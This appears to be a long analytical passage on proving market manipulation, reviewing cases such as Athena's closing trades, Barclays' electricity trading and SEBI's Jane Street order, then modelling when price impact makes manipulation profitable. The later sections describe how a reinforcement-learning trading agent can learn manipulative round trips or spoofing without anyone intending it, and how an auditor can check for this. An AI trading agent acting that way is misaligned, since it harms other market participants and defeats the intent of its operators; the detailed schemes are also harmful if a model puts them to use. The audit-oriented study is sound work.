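The JPMorgan chats and testimony came from people who had worked together and could explain what they had meant. Their evidence connected orders that might otherwise have looked like many separate decisions. But the defence could attack it because cooperating witnesses have reasons to please prosecutors, a point Flotron's lawyer made to the jury.

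Wang's notes and his statement to investigators were admissions, and Coscia's deposition helped the prosecution almost as much because he could not explain his own design. The Mizuho case had no message describing a joint plan, but it still depended partly on testimony. The tribunal could question three traders about why they had placed the orders, and it did not believe their answers.

Fill rates, order lifetimes and cancellation rules can be proved without a witness to the trader's thoughts. In Coscia's case, this evidence would have been available even if Park had never testified, and it would have shown that the program displayed large orders and avoided trading them. Prosecutors would still have had to prove that Coscia wanted the program to work that way.

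## How cases built on executed trades are argued

Much of the evidence against Coscia came from comparing orders he wanted filled with orders he didn't. That comparison isn't possible when a trader wants every order filled. Suppose the call holder had bought the 4,000 shares before Friday's close without displaying any other orders. The records would show ordinary purchases at market prices, and the investigator would have to prove that the holder made them to raise the value of the options.

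Investigators can put four tests to such a record:

- Did the first leg lose money on its own?
- Did the trader have another position large enough to gain from the price move?
- Did the timing and aggressiveness of the trades fit a wish to move the price?
- What would the price have been without those trades?

A loss on the first leg suggests that the trader expected a benefit elsewhere, but honest traders often lose money on hedges, and a manipulator can make money on the first leg if the market moves in its favor. To judge the other position, the investigator needs position records for every company in the group, because a gain of 100 on one firm's options is a net gain of only 10 if a sister firm loses 90 on the same price move.

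Timing and aggressiveness matter because a buyer who wants shares cheaply usually spreads out its purchases and waits for sellers to accept its bids. A buyer who wants to raise the price does better by buying large amounts at whatever price sellers ask during the minutes that set the settlement price. However, index funds also buy heavily at the close, because the returns they are supposed to match are calculated from closing prices.

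The hardest thing to establish is what the price would have been without the trades, and the lack of such an estimate hurt the CFTC in the DRW case. One way to estimate it is from related prices. Suppose a bank's shares normally move 1.2% when other bank shares move 1%. If the others rise 0.5% while the suspect is buying and this bank rises 1%, the expected rise is 0.6%, and 0.4% is unexplained. News about the bank could also explain the 0.4%, so the investigator would check for news and see whether the price fell back once the buying stopped.

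### When a losing trade pays

The first two tests can be combined in a break-even calculation:

net profit = (gain on the other position per 1% move × size of the move in %) − loss on the first leg

Suppose a trader loses 60 by buying and reselling shares, and the trades move an index by 1%. The trades and options together are profitable only if the trader's options gain more than 60 from that move. If the options gain 100, the net profit is 40.

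The result depends on how far the purchases move the index. If they moved it by only 0.5%, the options would gain 50 and the trader would lose 10 overall. For the trader to profit, the index must also still be higher when the options settle or the trader sells them. If the trader resells the shares before then and the index falls back, the trader still loses 60 and gains nothing on the options.

A positive result shows that the trader had a motive, but not that the trader acted on it, since someone who bought the shares for an unrelated reason while holding the same options would also end up 40 ahead. A negative result can be more informative. If the options gained only 20 per 1%, the purchases would have cost the trader 40 overall, and the investigator should look for a hidden position or an innocent explanation.

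### Athena's algorithm at the close

In October 2014 the SEC announced a settlement with Athena Capital Research, a New York high-frequency trading firm, over trading at the Nasdaq close in the second half of 2009. The trading affected thousands of shares. It was the SEC's first manipulation case against a high-frequency trader.

Nasdaq sets closing prices in an auction, and in the last minutes of the day it announces whether there are more buyers or sellers. When there were more buyers, Athena would place an order to sell in the auction, then buy the same shares in the ordinary market before the auction took place. According to the SEC, it bought most aggressively in the final two seconds, which pushed up the price its auction order would get. For example, if Athena had bought 10,000 shares at an average of $20.02 and its last purchases had lifted the closing price to $20.05, it would have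 made $300.

Athena's trades were real, and it profited from the same shares within minutes, so it didn't need a large derivative position. Timing was the strongest evidence in the trading record, as Athena accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected shares in the seconds before the close. The SEC also had internal emails and the algorithm's name, "Gravy". Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings, and maintained that it had helped meet demand for liquidity at the close.

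### Barclays and the electricity indexes

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, brought a case against Barclays that depended much more on losses. It alleged that between 2006 and 2008 the bank's traders bought and sold next-day electricity at four trading points in the western United States to move daily price indexes. Barclays held swaps whose payments depended on those indexes. FERC argued that the bank accepted losses on the electricity because the swaps gained more.

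The traders first took on commitments to deliver or receive electricity that ran in the opposite direction to the swaps. They then had to trade next-day electricity to cancel those commitments. FERC alleged that they did so in a way designed to move the index. Barclays denied manipulation and argued that it had made ordinary trades with willing counterparties.

FERC's anti-manipulation rule is modelled on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, so FERC had to prove a fraudulent scheme and a guilty state of mind but not an artificial price. In 2013 it ordered Barclays to pay a $435 million penalty and give up $34.9 million in profits. Barclays fought the order in federal court and settled in 2017 for $105 million without admitting the allegations, so no court decided whether the losses and the swaps proved FERC's case.

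### Jane Street's trading on 17 January 2024

SEBI's case against Jane Street, a New York trading firm, is much larger and also remains undecided. SEBI issued an interim order on 3 July 2025, before hearing the firm's response to its allegations. The order, reproduced in full in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), makes only prima facie findings.

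BANKNIFTY is an index of 12 bank shares. On 17 January 2024, when its weekly options expired, turnover in those options was 353 times turnover in the shares, after adjusting for how closely the options followed the index. About 1.6 million participants traded the options, while 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks in the index. SEBI argued that a firm could therefore move the index by trading the shares and profit in the larger options market.

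The index opened at 46,574, down from the previous day's close of 48,125, a fall that press reports linked to disappointing results from HDFC Bank. SEBI divided Jane Street's trading that day into two phases.

| | 9.15 to about 11.47 a.m. | 11.49 a.m. to 3.30 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Bank shares and futures | Bought ₹43.7 billion | Sold ₹53.7 billion |
| BANKNIFTY options | Added ₹321 billion of bearish exposure | Closed some positions and let others expire |
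| SEBI's interpretation | Buying supported the index, so calls fetched more and puts cost less | Selling pushed the index down, so the options gained |

The exposure figure is the size of the index position that would gain or lose about as much as the options when the index moves slightly. A position with ₹321 billion of bearish exposure gains about ₹3.2 billion if the index falls 1%, although its exposure changes as the index moves.

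Jane Street lost ₹616 million on its intraday trading in shares and futures and made ₹7.35 billion on BANKNIFTY options. By 11.47 a.m. its bearish options exposure had reached ₹394 billion, including what it held at the start of the day. A fall of 0.16% in the index, or about 70 points, would have covered the loss.

SEBI's evidence clearly satisfies the first two tests for that day. But the size of the options profit does not show how far Jane Street moved the index, because the market was already falling on bad news and a trader with the same options and no shares would also have made money from the decline.

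The alleged scheme also depended on several companies, because foreign portfolio investors in India cannot buy and sell shares within the same day. An Indian company in the Jane Street group carried out the intraday share trades, while the group's foreign companies took large positions in futures and options.

### How SEBI measured aggressiveness

Jane Street accounted for 15% to 25% of trading in most of the bank shares during its buying phase. SEBI also found that, of the 15,316 orders that led to the firm's purchases of ICICI Bank shares, 48% were priced above the last trade and 11% below it.

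SEBI then compared the price of each Jane Street trade with the price of the trade immediately before it, and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank shares, the total was plus ₹1,652.85, even though the share price fell from ₹994.20 to ₹987.75 while Jane Street was buying. SEBI attributed minus ₹1,659.30 to everyone else. Across all the bank shares, weighted by their importance in the index, Jane Street's total was about plus 49,000 points.

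These totals cannot be estimates of what would have happened without Jane Street. The index stood at around 47,000, so removing 49,000 points would put it below zero. The order book used earlier shows why the totals grow so large. Suppose a buyer pays the asking price of 100.1, a seller then accepts the bid of 99.9, and this happens 1,000 times. The buyers' total is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 and the sellers' total is minus 200, but the price ends where it started.

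The calculation does show that Jane Street repeatedly paid the asking price to buy quickly, which is relevant to the third test. It does not resolve the fourth, and SEBI's order contains no estimate of where the index would have been without the firm's trades.

### How SEBI chose the days

SEBI started with profits. It examined trading from 1 January 2023 to 31 March 2025 and found that BANKNIFTY options had produced 40% of Jane Street's profits on index options. It then narrowed down the days:

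1. It ranked all days by Jane Street's profit on BANKNIFTY options and kept the top 30.
2. It kept the 19 of those on which options expired.
3. It reviewed the trading on those 19 days minute by minute and kept 17.
4. It added one day from its preliminary review, which made 18.

Fifteen of the 18 days showed the two-phase pattern of 17 January. On the other three, Jane Street concentrated its trading near the close. SEBI later added three days in May 2025 involving the broader NIFTY index, for a total of 21.

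On the 15 two-phase days, Jane Street made ₹39.1 billion on BANKNIFTY options and lost about ₹2 billion on intraday trades in the underlying shares and futures. SEBI argued that the share and futures trades had no economic purpose of their own, and cited the statement in a 2018 Indian Supreme Court judgment that "nobody intentionally trades for loss". Repeated losses are harder to dismiss than a loss on a single day.

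The selection method weakens the evidence from the options profits, though. SEBI began with the 30 most profitable days, so large profits on them are no surprise. If Jane Street had traded shares in the same way on other expiry days and lost money on the options, those days would not have been selected. Flotron's lawyer raised a similar complaint about selected episodes. SEBI acknowledged that profits do not indicate illegality and said it had used them only to find days for closer study. A better test would select every day with the two-phase pattern and then calculate the options results.

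Jane Street made about 26% of its BANKNIFTY options profits for the period on those 18 days. SEBI said it had yet to investigate the rest of the firm's trading.

### The closing-hour strategy

SEBI called the other pattern "extended marking the close". Its main example is 10 July 2024, when Jane Street traded little in the underlying shares until 2.30 p.m. In the last hour it sold ₹28 billion of bank shares, stock futures and index futures, and made up more than 35% of trading in each of the stock futures, while its bearish options exposure grew from ₹272 billion to ₹442 billion. BANKNIFTY options settled against the volume-weighted average share prices of the last half hour, and Jane Street made ₹2.25 billion on them.

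The timing fits marking the close well, but the loss test is of little use here. Jane Street's intraday losses were ₹2.01 billion across all 18 days, but just under ₹2 billion of that came from the 15 two-phase days, leaving only about ₹13 million for the three closing-hour days. A firm that sells near the close and doesn't buy back until later has little intraday loss to measure.

Evidence of the price effect is also weaker than the text of the order suggests. SEBI described a sharp fall in the index in the last 45 to 60 minutes, but its table shows that BANKNIFTY futures were at 52,283 when Jane Street began selling them and 52,312 when it finished. Eight of the 11 stock futures it sold also ended higher. The sales may have stopped prices rising further, but showing that would require an estimate of where prices would have gone without them.

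The May 2025 days matter partly because Jane Street had already been warned. On 6 February the National Stock Exchange (NSE), acting on SEBI's instructions, told the firm to avoid large options positions and the kind of trading the exchange regarded as manipulative. On 15 May the firm bought ₹49.1 billion of stock futures and ₹25.1 billion of NIFTY futures in the last two hours. Its NIFTY options exposure moved from ₹171 billion bearish to ₹383 billion bullish over the day, and it made ₹1.68 billion on the options.

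SEBI treated this as defiance of the warning. It also noted that Jane Street had avoided the share market and used only futures, and interpreted this as an attempt to appear compliant. By SEBI's own measure, however, the firm's trades accounted for little of some price rises. Reliance futures rose ₹18.30 while Jane Street was buying, and SEBI attributed ₹2.90 of that to the firm.

SEBI's findings include violations of regulation 4(2)(e), on manipulating prices and benchmarks, and regulation 4(2)(a), on knowingly creating a misleading appearance of trading. SEBI did not find a violation of regulation 4(2)(b), which Kochar's article on the case lists.

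### Jane Street's defence

Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026) reports that Jane Street denies manipulation and says its trades were conventional index arbitrage. An arbitrageur buys something where it is cheap and sells a close equivalent where it is expensive. Selling a call and buying a put with the same strike price has almost the same effect as selling the index. If the options imply a higher index level than the shares do, the arbitrageur can buy the shares, sell the index through options and keep the difference.

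The option prices in SEBI's order suggest that such a difference existed on the morning of 17 January. At the end of the 9.16 minute, a call with a strike of 47,100 cost 290.35 and the matching put cost 212.05. Selling the call and buying the put amounted to selling the index at 47,100 + 290.35 − 212.05, or about 47,178. The index calculated from share prices was 46,879, 299 points lower. By the end of the 9.22 minute, the gap had shrunk to about 9 points.

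An arbitrageur would have had good reason to buy bank shares quickly in those minutes, and this would have helped close the gap. The prices also complicate SEBI's account of calls becoming more expensive, because the call fell from 290.35 to 242.65 between 9.16 and 9.22 while the index rose by about 298 points. These prices may not be reliable so soon after a turbulent opening, and they cover only a small part of the buying phase.

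Arbitrage does not easily explain the amounts, however. In the first eight minutes Jane Street bought ₹5.7 billion of shares and futures in the six largest banks, and added ₹87.5 billion of bearish exposure through options. Ordinary arbitrage would roughly match the two sides, so it would account for less than a tenth of the options. The rest was a bet that the index would fall. Such a bet is legal, and because the options market is much larger, a firm might be unable to buy enough shares to match the options it can sell. SEBI alleges that the share purchases improved the price at which Jane Street placed the bet.

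The later sales are also hard to explain as arbitrage. An arbitrageur who had bought shares against these options would normally hold them until the final half hour and sell them as the options settled. Jane Street began selling at 11.49 a.m., and by 1.15 p.m. it had sold all the Punjab National Bank shares it bought that morning. Its bearish options exposure kept growing until about 1.53 p.m., so the sales added to its overall bet on a fall.

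In August 2024 Jane Street told SEBI that its trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta", or reduce exposure to index moves. SEBI dismissed this as a bland statement. Buying shares against bearish options does reduce exposure, so the explanation fits the morning trades better than the early afternoon ones. Positions that SEBI left out of its calculation could change that assessment, and Jane Street is best placed to identify them.

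The firm also says the market did not follow its trades. Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the tribunal that index stocks had risen when Jane Street sold shares, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The prices for 10 July 2024 are consistent with this. The argument challenges SEBI's claim that the sales drove the index down, but it is incomplete because heavy selling can hold back a rising price.

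### The earlier surveillance reports

Jane Street's other main argument is that the authorities had already examined its trading. The NSE completed a report in November 2024, and SEBI's Integrated Surveillance Department completed another in December. According to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026), the firm claims that neither report found evidence of manipulation.

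Both reports covered January 2023 to April 2024. Twelve of SEBI's 21 days fall in that period, including its main example, 17 January 2024. If the firm has described the reports correctly, two teams reviewed that example and did not reach the conclusion SEBI reached seven months later. The interim order lists the NSE report in its timeline but does not give the report's conclusion.

How much weight the reports deserve depends on their methods. A team could easily have missed a scheme involving options if it checked only whether each share trade looked normal. Finding nothing after comparing both markets minute by minute would be strong evidence for the defence. The reports also cannot show that the trading was legitimate on the nine later days, including all three after the NSE's warning.

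### The tribunal appeal

Jane Street's case before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal seeks access to documents and does not challenge the interim order, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). The firm wants the surveillance department's report, correspondence between SEBI and the NSE, and trading records with details that SEBI had redacted. SEBI's lawyer called the requests an attempt to delay the investigation. He said the firm had already received 10 gigabytes of data and had never filed a reply to the order.

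SEBI told the tribunal that Jane Street should explain its trading, and that the order would "probably be vacated" if the explanation satisfied the regulator. Jane Street understandably wants more records before answering, because its experts would need to know in detail what other traders were doing to estimate what prices would have been without its trades. The names of those traders matter less, and Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports SEBI's argument that the names are irrelevant because SEBI has not alleged collusion.

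The tribunal reserved its order on 21 October 2026, and no ruling had appeared by early December. SEBI says it is still investigating and has not issued a show-cause notice, the formal step of asking a firm to answer charges.

SEBI had required Jane Street to deposit ₹48.4 billion (about $500 million), the whole options profit from the 21 days, with no deduction for losses on shares and futures. SEBI lifted the trading ban on 18 July 2025 after the firm paid, but Deccan Chronicle reported in October 2026 that Jane Street had not resumed trading in India.

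### SEBI's measures in 2026

In September 2026 SEBI took action against two related traders over a similar pattern. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that they allegedly used alternating futures trades to distort prices and profit on options, mainly in smaller and less liquid stocks. A trade of a given size usually moves the price of such stocks more than that of a large bank's shares, so SEBI may find the price effect easier to show.

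In January 2026 SEBI also announced that, from August, a closing auction would set the closing price of shares that have derivatives, replacing the average price over the last half hour. Under the averaging method, a trader who raises the price by 1% for trades making up 30% of the half hour's volume lifts the close by only 0.3%. Moving the auction price by 1% changes the close by the full 1%, but this may take far more money because the auction gathers many orders in one place.

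The effect on manipulation will depend on how much trading the auction attracts and which price SEBI uses to settle options. In early October, Business Standard carried reports that SEBI might partly reverse its derivative settlement rules after objections, and that SEBI's review of the auction had drawn more than 20,000 responses.

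## When a market rewards a trader for moving its own price

SEBI's investigators started with Jane Street's profits and worked back to the trades. An auditor examining a trading agent before anything has gone wrong has no suspicious profits to start from, but can work out whether moving the price would be profitable in the agent's market. If it would, an agent trained to make money might learn to do it even if nobody wants it to.

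### Round trips and permanent impact

The simplest test leaves out options, bonuses and every other outside position. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) defines price manipulation as a series of trades that begins and ends with no holding (a round trip) and has a positive expected profit. Unlike the legal definitions, this one does not involve intent, deception or an artificial price. The trader in the model has no opinion about where the price is heading and knows only how trades move it.

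A trade can have both a temporary and a permanent impact on the price. Temporary impact is the extra amount a buyer pays, or the discount a seller accepts, to complete the trade, and it disappears before the next one. Permanent impact is the price change that remains. It can produce a profit because a trader who already holds shares can raise their price by buying more.

Huberman and Stanzl proved that if price impact stays the same over time, permanent impact must be proportional to the size of the trade. Otherwise, a trader who can trade often enough can make a profitable round trip. For example, if purchases move the price more than sales of the same size, the trader can buy a fixed quantity *m* times and then sell it *m* times. The expected gain grows with *m*², so it eventually exceeds the fixed costs of trading. If small trades move the price more per share than large ones, the trader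 can buy in small pieces and sell in large blocks.

### Five trades in two markets

The expected cash from a round trip is:

expected cash = Σ *f*(*v*ₜ)*q*ₜ − *κ* Σ *v*ₜ²

Here *v*ₜ is the trade at step *t*, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. The holding after the trade is *q*ₜ, and the trade permanently changes the price by *f*(*v*ₜ). A buyer of *v* units pays *κv* above the market price just before the trade, and a seller receives that much less. The first sum is the value that the trader's own price moves add to the holding, and the second is the cost of trading.

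Suppose the price starts at 100 and *κ* is 0.6. A trader buys 0.25 units four times, then sells 1 unit. Each purchase raises the price by 0.25 in a linear market, where *f*(*v*) = *v*, and by √0.25 = 0.5 in a square-root market.

| Step | Trade | Holding after | Price, linear | Cash, linear | Price, square root | Cash, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 0.25 | 0.25 | 100.15 | −25.0375 | 100.15 | −25.0375 |
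| 2 | Buy 0.25 | 0.50 | 100.40 | −25.1000 | 100.65 | −25.1625 |
| 3 | Buy 0.25 | 0.75 | 100.65 | −25.1625 | 101.15 | −25.2875 |
| 4 | Buy 0.25 | 1.00 | 100.90 | −25.2250 | 101.65 | −25.4125 |
| 5 | Sell 1 | 0 | 100.40 | +100.4000 | 101.40 | +101.4000 |
| Total | | | | −0.125 | | +0.50 |

The formula gives the same totals. The trading cost is 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 in both markets, while the first sum is 0.625 in the linear market and 1.25 in the square-root market. In the square-root market, the four purchases raise the price by 2 and the sale lowers it by only 1.

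The trader receives all its income at step 5. Anyone who looked only at the first four steps would see it paying more and more for the same thing.

Rearranging the trades would not make the round trip profitable in the linear market. The first sum equals half of Σ *v*ₜ² for any round trip in that market, so the result is (0.5 − *κ*) Σ *v*ₜ², which is negative whenever *κ* is above 0.5. If *κ* were 0.4, even the linear market would reward manipulation. An auditor therefore has to measure the cost of trading as well as the shape of the impact.

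Even with a high *κ*, a trader can profit from manipulating the square-root market by making smaller trades. With *κ* at 2, the five trades lose 1.25, but the same trades at a tenth of the size gain about 0.015, because shrinking them reduces the cost faster than the benefit. The gap between bid and ask deters manipulation better, since it costs the same per unit on small trades as on large ones. In the original example, a gap of 0.50 would cancel the gain.

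Linear impact can also let a trader profit from moving the price if the size of the impact changes during the day. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, the price starts at 10 and each unit bought raises it by 1 for the first two steps, but trades at the third step have no impact. A trader who buys one unit at 11 and another at 12 can then sell both at 12, for a profit of 1. Buying in a thin market before selling into a deep closing auction could work the same way, provided the auction price stays near the raised price.

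Another of their examples has two assets. Buying a share of A raises A's price by $1 and B's by 50 cents, while buying a share of B raises only B's price, by $1. A trader who buys three shares of B and then eight of A, one at a time, then sells the B shares followed by the A shares, makes $1. Ruling this out requires trades in A to affect B's price exactly as much as trades in B affect A's.

Even a market that passes all these tests is safe only from traders who start with no holdings. In the linear market above, the price reaches 101 after the fourth purchase. A trader who already held a call option with a strike of 100 that settled at that moment would receive 1, far more than the 0.125 lost on the round trip.

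### When impact fades

In real markets, much of the impact fades gradually. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, extended the analysis to this case and showed that the shape of the impact restricts how it can fade without allowing profitable round trips. Exponential decay, in which the price loses a fixed share of the remaining impact every minute, prevents them only if impact is linear. If impact is nonlinear, a trader can finish before much of it has faded, so it acts almost like permanent impact. *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* (2014) showed that a market could satisfy Gatheral's conditions and still allow manipulation.

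Real impact is not linear. Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025), in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*, describe the well-documented square-root law:

price change ÷ daily volatility = *Y* × √(quantity ÷ daily volume)

*Y* is usually between 0.5 and 1. If a share's daily volatility is 2% and *Y* is 0.5, buying 1% of its daily volume raises the price by about 0.1%.

The law applies to a whole order, however the trader splits it, so later pieces move the price less than earlier ones. It therefore doesn't describe the profitable market in the example, although it seems to. Under the law, the four purchases of 0.25 would raise the price by √1 = 1 in total, instead of 2, and the five trades would lose about 0.27.

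Lee (2026), in *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models*, proved that when impact fades slowly, some round trip makes money if a model applies the square-root rule to each trade and then lets the effect fade. No round trip makes money if the model first adds up what remains of past trades and then applies the square root to the total. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) also rules out profitable round trips while keeping impact curved, by having other traders' orders push back against the price change.

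A simulation's designer can therefore decide whether manipulation is profitable before any agent starts training. Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) simulated a market with a learning agent in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*. They found repeated manipulation cycles under square-root impact, even without retail traders following the trend. The cycles disappeared under linear impact.

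### What a learning agent found

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an agent could learn a profitable round trip without knowing how its trades moved the price. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward.

In their simulated market, a trade of size *v* permanently moved the price by 0.0001 × |*v*|^0.1, and *κ* was 0.0003. This impact is much more curved than a square root, since a trade ten times as large moves the price only 26% more. The price also changed randomly. Each episode had 21 steps, and the agent could trade up to 15 units at a time. It saw only its holding, the step number and the price. One neural network chose the trades while another estimated the future reward. After 500 training episodes, the researchers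 tested the agent in 1,000 new runs.

One method used for comparison had the correct formula for the market but had to estimate the three impact parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The tests also included two plans calculated from the true parameters. One used a single buying speed and a single selling speed, and the other could vary every trade.

The table shows average cash multiplied by 10,000. For the first three rows, the brackets contain the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that far from zero if the true average were zero. For the estimation method, the brackets contain the share of 100 repetitions in which the result differed significantly from zero.

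| Method | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed plan, true parameters | 32 (0.48) | 14 (0.07) | 13 (0.01) |
| Flexible plan, true parameters | 48 (0.58) | 25 (0.11) | 23 (0.02) |
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 11 (0.40) | 5 (0.01) | 5 (0.001) |
| Estimates from 500 orders | −5,942 (46%) | −2,562 (34%) | −1,071 (54%) |
| Estimates from 5,000 orders | −4,082 (33%) | 1 (5%) | 13 (36%) |

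At the middle volatility, only the agent made a profit that was significant at the 5% level. Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe the two-speed plan and the estimates from 5,000 orders as significantly profitable there, but their table does not support this. The plan's p-value was 0.07, and the profit from the estimates differed significantly from zero in 5% of repetitions, which is what chance would produce.

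With 500 episodes or orders each, the agent beat the estimation method at every volatility. At the middle volatility, the estimation method's average loss was about 100 times the flexible plan's gain. Its estimates of the exponent averaged 0.79, with a standard error of 0.94, while the true value was 0.1. Poor estimates can lead to oversized trades, which are expensive because cost rises with the square of trade size. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) likewise shows that some errors about impact can turn profits into losses. With 5,000 orders and the lowest volatility, however, the estimation method earned more than twice as much as the agent.

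The comparison is also uneven because the researchers repeated the estimation method 100 times but reported one set of test results for the agent. The table therefore does not show how reliably the training works.

### How much the agent discovered

The agent learned to buy for 20 steps, then sold everything at step 21. It did not have to discover that final sale, because the simulation required every episode to end with no holding.

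The reward also largely determined whether the agent bought or sold first. At each step it was *S*ₜ*v*ₜ − *κv*ₜ², where *S*ₜ is the price. This counts money spent on purchases as a gain, so it favours buying, as Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge. When they reversed the sign of the first term, which brought the reward closer to the real cash flow, the agent learned to sell first. Either order can be profitable in this market because purchases and sales have equal and opposite effects.

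The agent therefore only had to find a suitable trade size and trade steadily in one direction. Under the study's formula, 20 equal purchases followed by one sale make money on average if each purchase is smaller than about 0.14 units. The best size is about 0.07, which earns 0.0005, or 5 in the table's units. The agent earned roughly the same. It could have doubled its profit by selling over the last three or four steps, but it did not discover this.

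"Discover" fairly describes how the agent found the trade size, since it started with much larger trades and had no estimates of impact. But the word is too strong for the scheme as a whole, because the sale was forced. The forced sale is realistic, since trading firms often require programs to end the day with no position. A rule meant to limit risk could therefore complete the scheme for an agent that had learned only to buy.

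### What to measure in the real market

The market in this study never loses its permanent impact. Naviglio, Bormetti and colleagues (2025), in *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?*, point out that real prices usually move part of the way back after a large order ends, which does not fit such a model. An auditor therefore needs measurements from the instruments the agent actually trades:

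- how far purchases and sales of different sizes move the price, and whether splitting an order changes the total;
- how much of the move remains when the agent usually reverses its position;
- the bid-ask gap, fees and temporary impact at the agent's usual trade sizes;
- how these change during the day, and how trades in one instrument affect related ones.

The auditor can then calculate the expected cash from the agent's actual sequence of trades, and from other sequences it could have chosen.

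How much of its own price impact an agent can exploit depends heavily on how soon it reverses its trades. Maitrier and colleagues fitted a decay curve to the price impact of artificial orders assembled from real trades in BNP Paribas shares. On that curve, an order that takes ten minutes still has about 74% of its peak impact ten minutes after it ends, and about half after 90 minutes. An agent that reverses within a few minutes can therefore still exploit most of the impact.

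Models fitted to public data can misrepresent price impact. Naviglio and colleagues fitted models to trades in Microsoft and Amazon shares from June 2021. The models predicted that the price would rise almost in a straight line during a large purchase and barely fall afterwards, whereas with real orders the rise slows and then partly reverses, sharply. An auditor who trusted such a model might conclude that impact was close to linear and that round trips could not be profitable. *Is price-impact decay statistically identifiable by propagator estimation?* (2026) identifies another problem: a standard method will infer fading impact whenever prices move roughly like a random walk.

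The firm's own order records are more direct evidence, but they have a bias. If the firm buys when it expects prices to rise, some of the rise after its purchases would have happened anyway.

Noise can make the profit from manipulation hard to detect. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested three levels of volatility, and none of the methods made a significant profit at the highest, which was based on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. They concluded that high volatility prevents traders from exploiting the opportunity. But volatility does not appear in the expected-cash formula, so a given set of trades has the same average profit at all three levels. The spread of the agent's results also grew in proportion to volatility, which suggests that it traded in almost the same way each time. The agent was probably still moving the price at the highest volatility, but the test could no longer detect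 the profit.

At the realistic volatility, an auditor would need about 30,000 round trips to distinguish an average profit of 0.0005 from zero. At one round trip a day in one stock, that would take about 120 years. A firm running the agent in 1,000 stocks could collect that many in 30 trading days, though it would need more round trips if the stocks tended to move together.

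## How an agent with a short objective comes to serve a later profit

In the square-root market of the last section, the trader pays out cash in each of the first four steps and receives cash only at the fifth. An agent that counted only cash and ignored everything after its next step would never make the first purchase. Nor would it buy overpriced shares as the call holder did, or pay a fee to display a large order it didn't want to trade. So if an agent with a short nominal objective keeps accepting early losses that lead to later gains, something in its design, training or surroundings probably links the losses to the gains. This can happen in several ways, most of which leave the written objective unchanged.

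### How much the future counts

Most reinforcement learning programs express patience as a discount factor, *γ*, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *n* steps from now counts *γ*ⁿ times as much as a reward now. Suppose an order loses 1 immediately and brings a gain of 3 ten steps later. The agent should place it if:

3*γ*¹⁰ > 1, which means *γ* > (1/3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.896

With *γ* at 0.95, the later gain has a discounted value of 1.80, which makes the order worth placing, but with *γ* at 0.85 that value falls to 0.59 and the order is no longer worth placing.

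Programmers often set the discount factor *γ* between 0.95 and 0.99, usually to help training rather than with manipulation in mind. How far ahead the agent looks also depends on the length of a step. If *γ* is 0.99 and the agent acts once a second, a gain five minutes away counts for about 5% of its full value. If the agent acts once a minute, the same gain counts for about 95%. An auditor therefore needs both *γ* and the step length to work out the effective horizon.

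*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an early study, shows how the discount factor, *γ*, can determine whether manipulation is worthwhile. It represents a trader's progress towards a target as moves on a small grid. A blocked cell stands for a contract that nobody is selling, and a spoofing move shifts the block out of the way. The study sets *γ* at 0.95 and uses value iteration, which calculates the best move in every cell when the rules are fully known.

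From one cell, spoofing reached the target in two moves, while the honest path took four. Each move carried a penalty of 1. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after arrival, an assumption that fits the published results, reaching the target is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 at a discount factor *γ* of 0.95. The spoofing path is then worth −1 − 0.95 + 0.95² × 20 = 16.1, the honest path 12.6, and doing nothing 0. Under the same assumption, an agent with *γ* below about 0.71 would do nothing in that cell, because it would discount the later rewards too heavily for them to outweigh the penalties for two moves.

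In the study, penalizing spoofing by raising the cost of each spoofing move from 1 to 4.53 made honest moves best in every cell. The break-even cost calculated above for this cell is 4.52. Making the spoof unreliable worked less well, because spoofing remained among the best moves in some cells even when it shifted the block only one time in ten.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues chose grids on which manipulation could pay, and acknowledged that it might not be optimal on others. Their work did not test whether manipulation pays in a real market.

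### How a later reward reaches an earlier order

Value iteration needs to know the rules in advance, but a learning agent has to find out by trying things. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate for every combination of situation and action, and updates it after each attempt:

new estimate = reward now + *γ* × best estimate in the next situation

(In practice, the program usually blends this figure with the old estimate.)

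Suppose an agent holds shares that it could sell now for a profit of 10. If it first displays a large buy order, for a fee of 1, the price rises and the sale earns 50. The first time the agent displays the order, it sees only the fee, so it records −1. Then it sells, and records that selling at the raised price is worth 50. The next time it displays the order, with *γ* at 0.95, its estimate for displaying the order becomes −1 + 0.95 × 50 = 46.5, which is higher than the 10 from selling at once. If *γ* were 0, the estimate would stay at −1 however often the agent displayed the order.

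The reward for the second leg propagates back, one step at a time, to the first leg, so the agent can learn the first leg without being rewarded for it directly.

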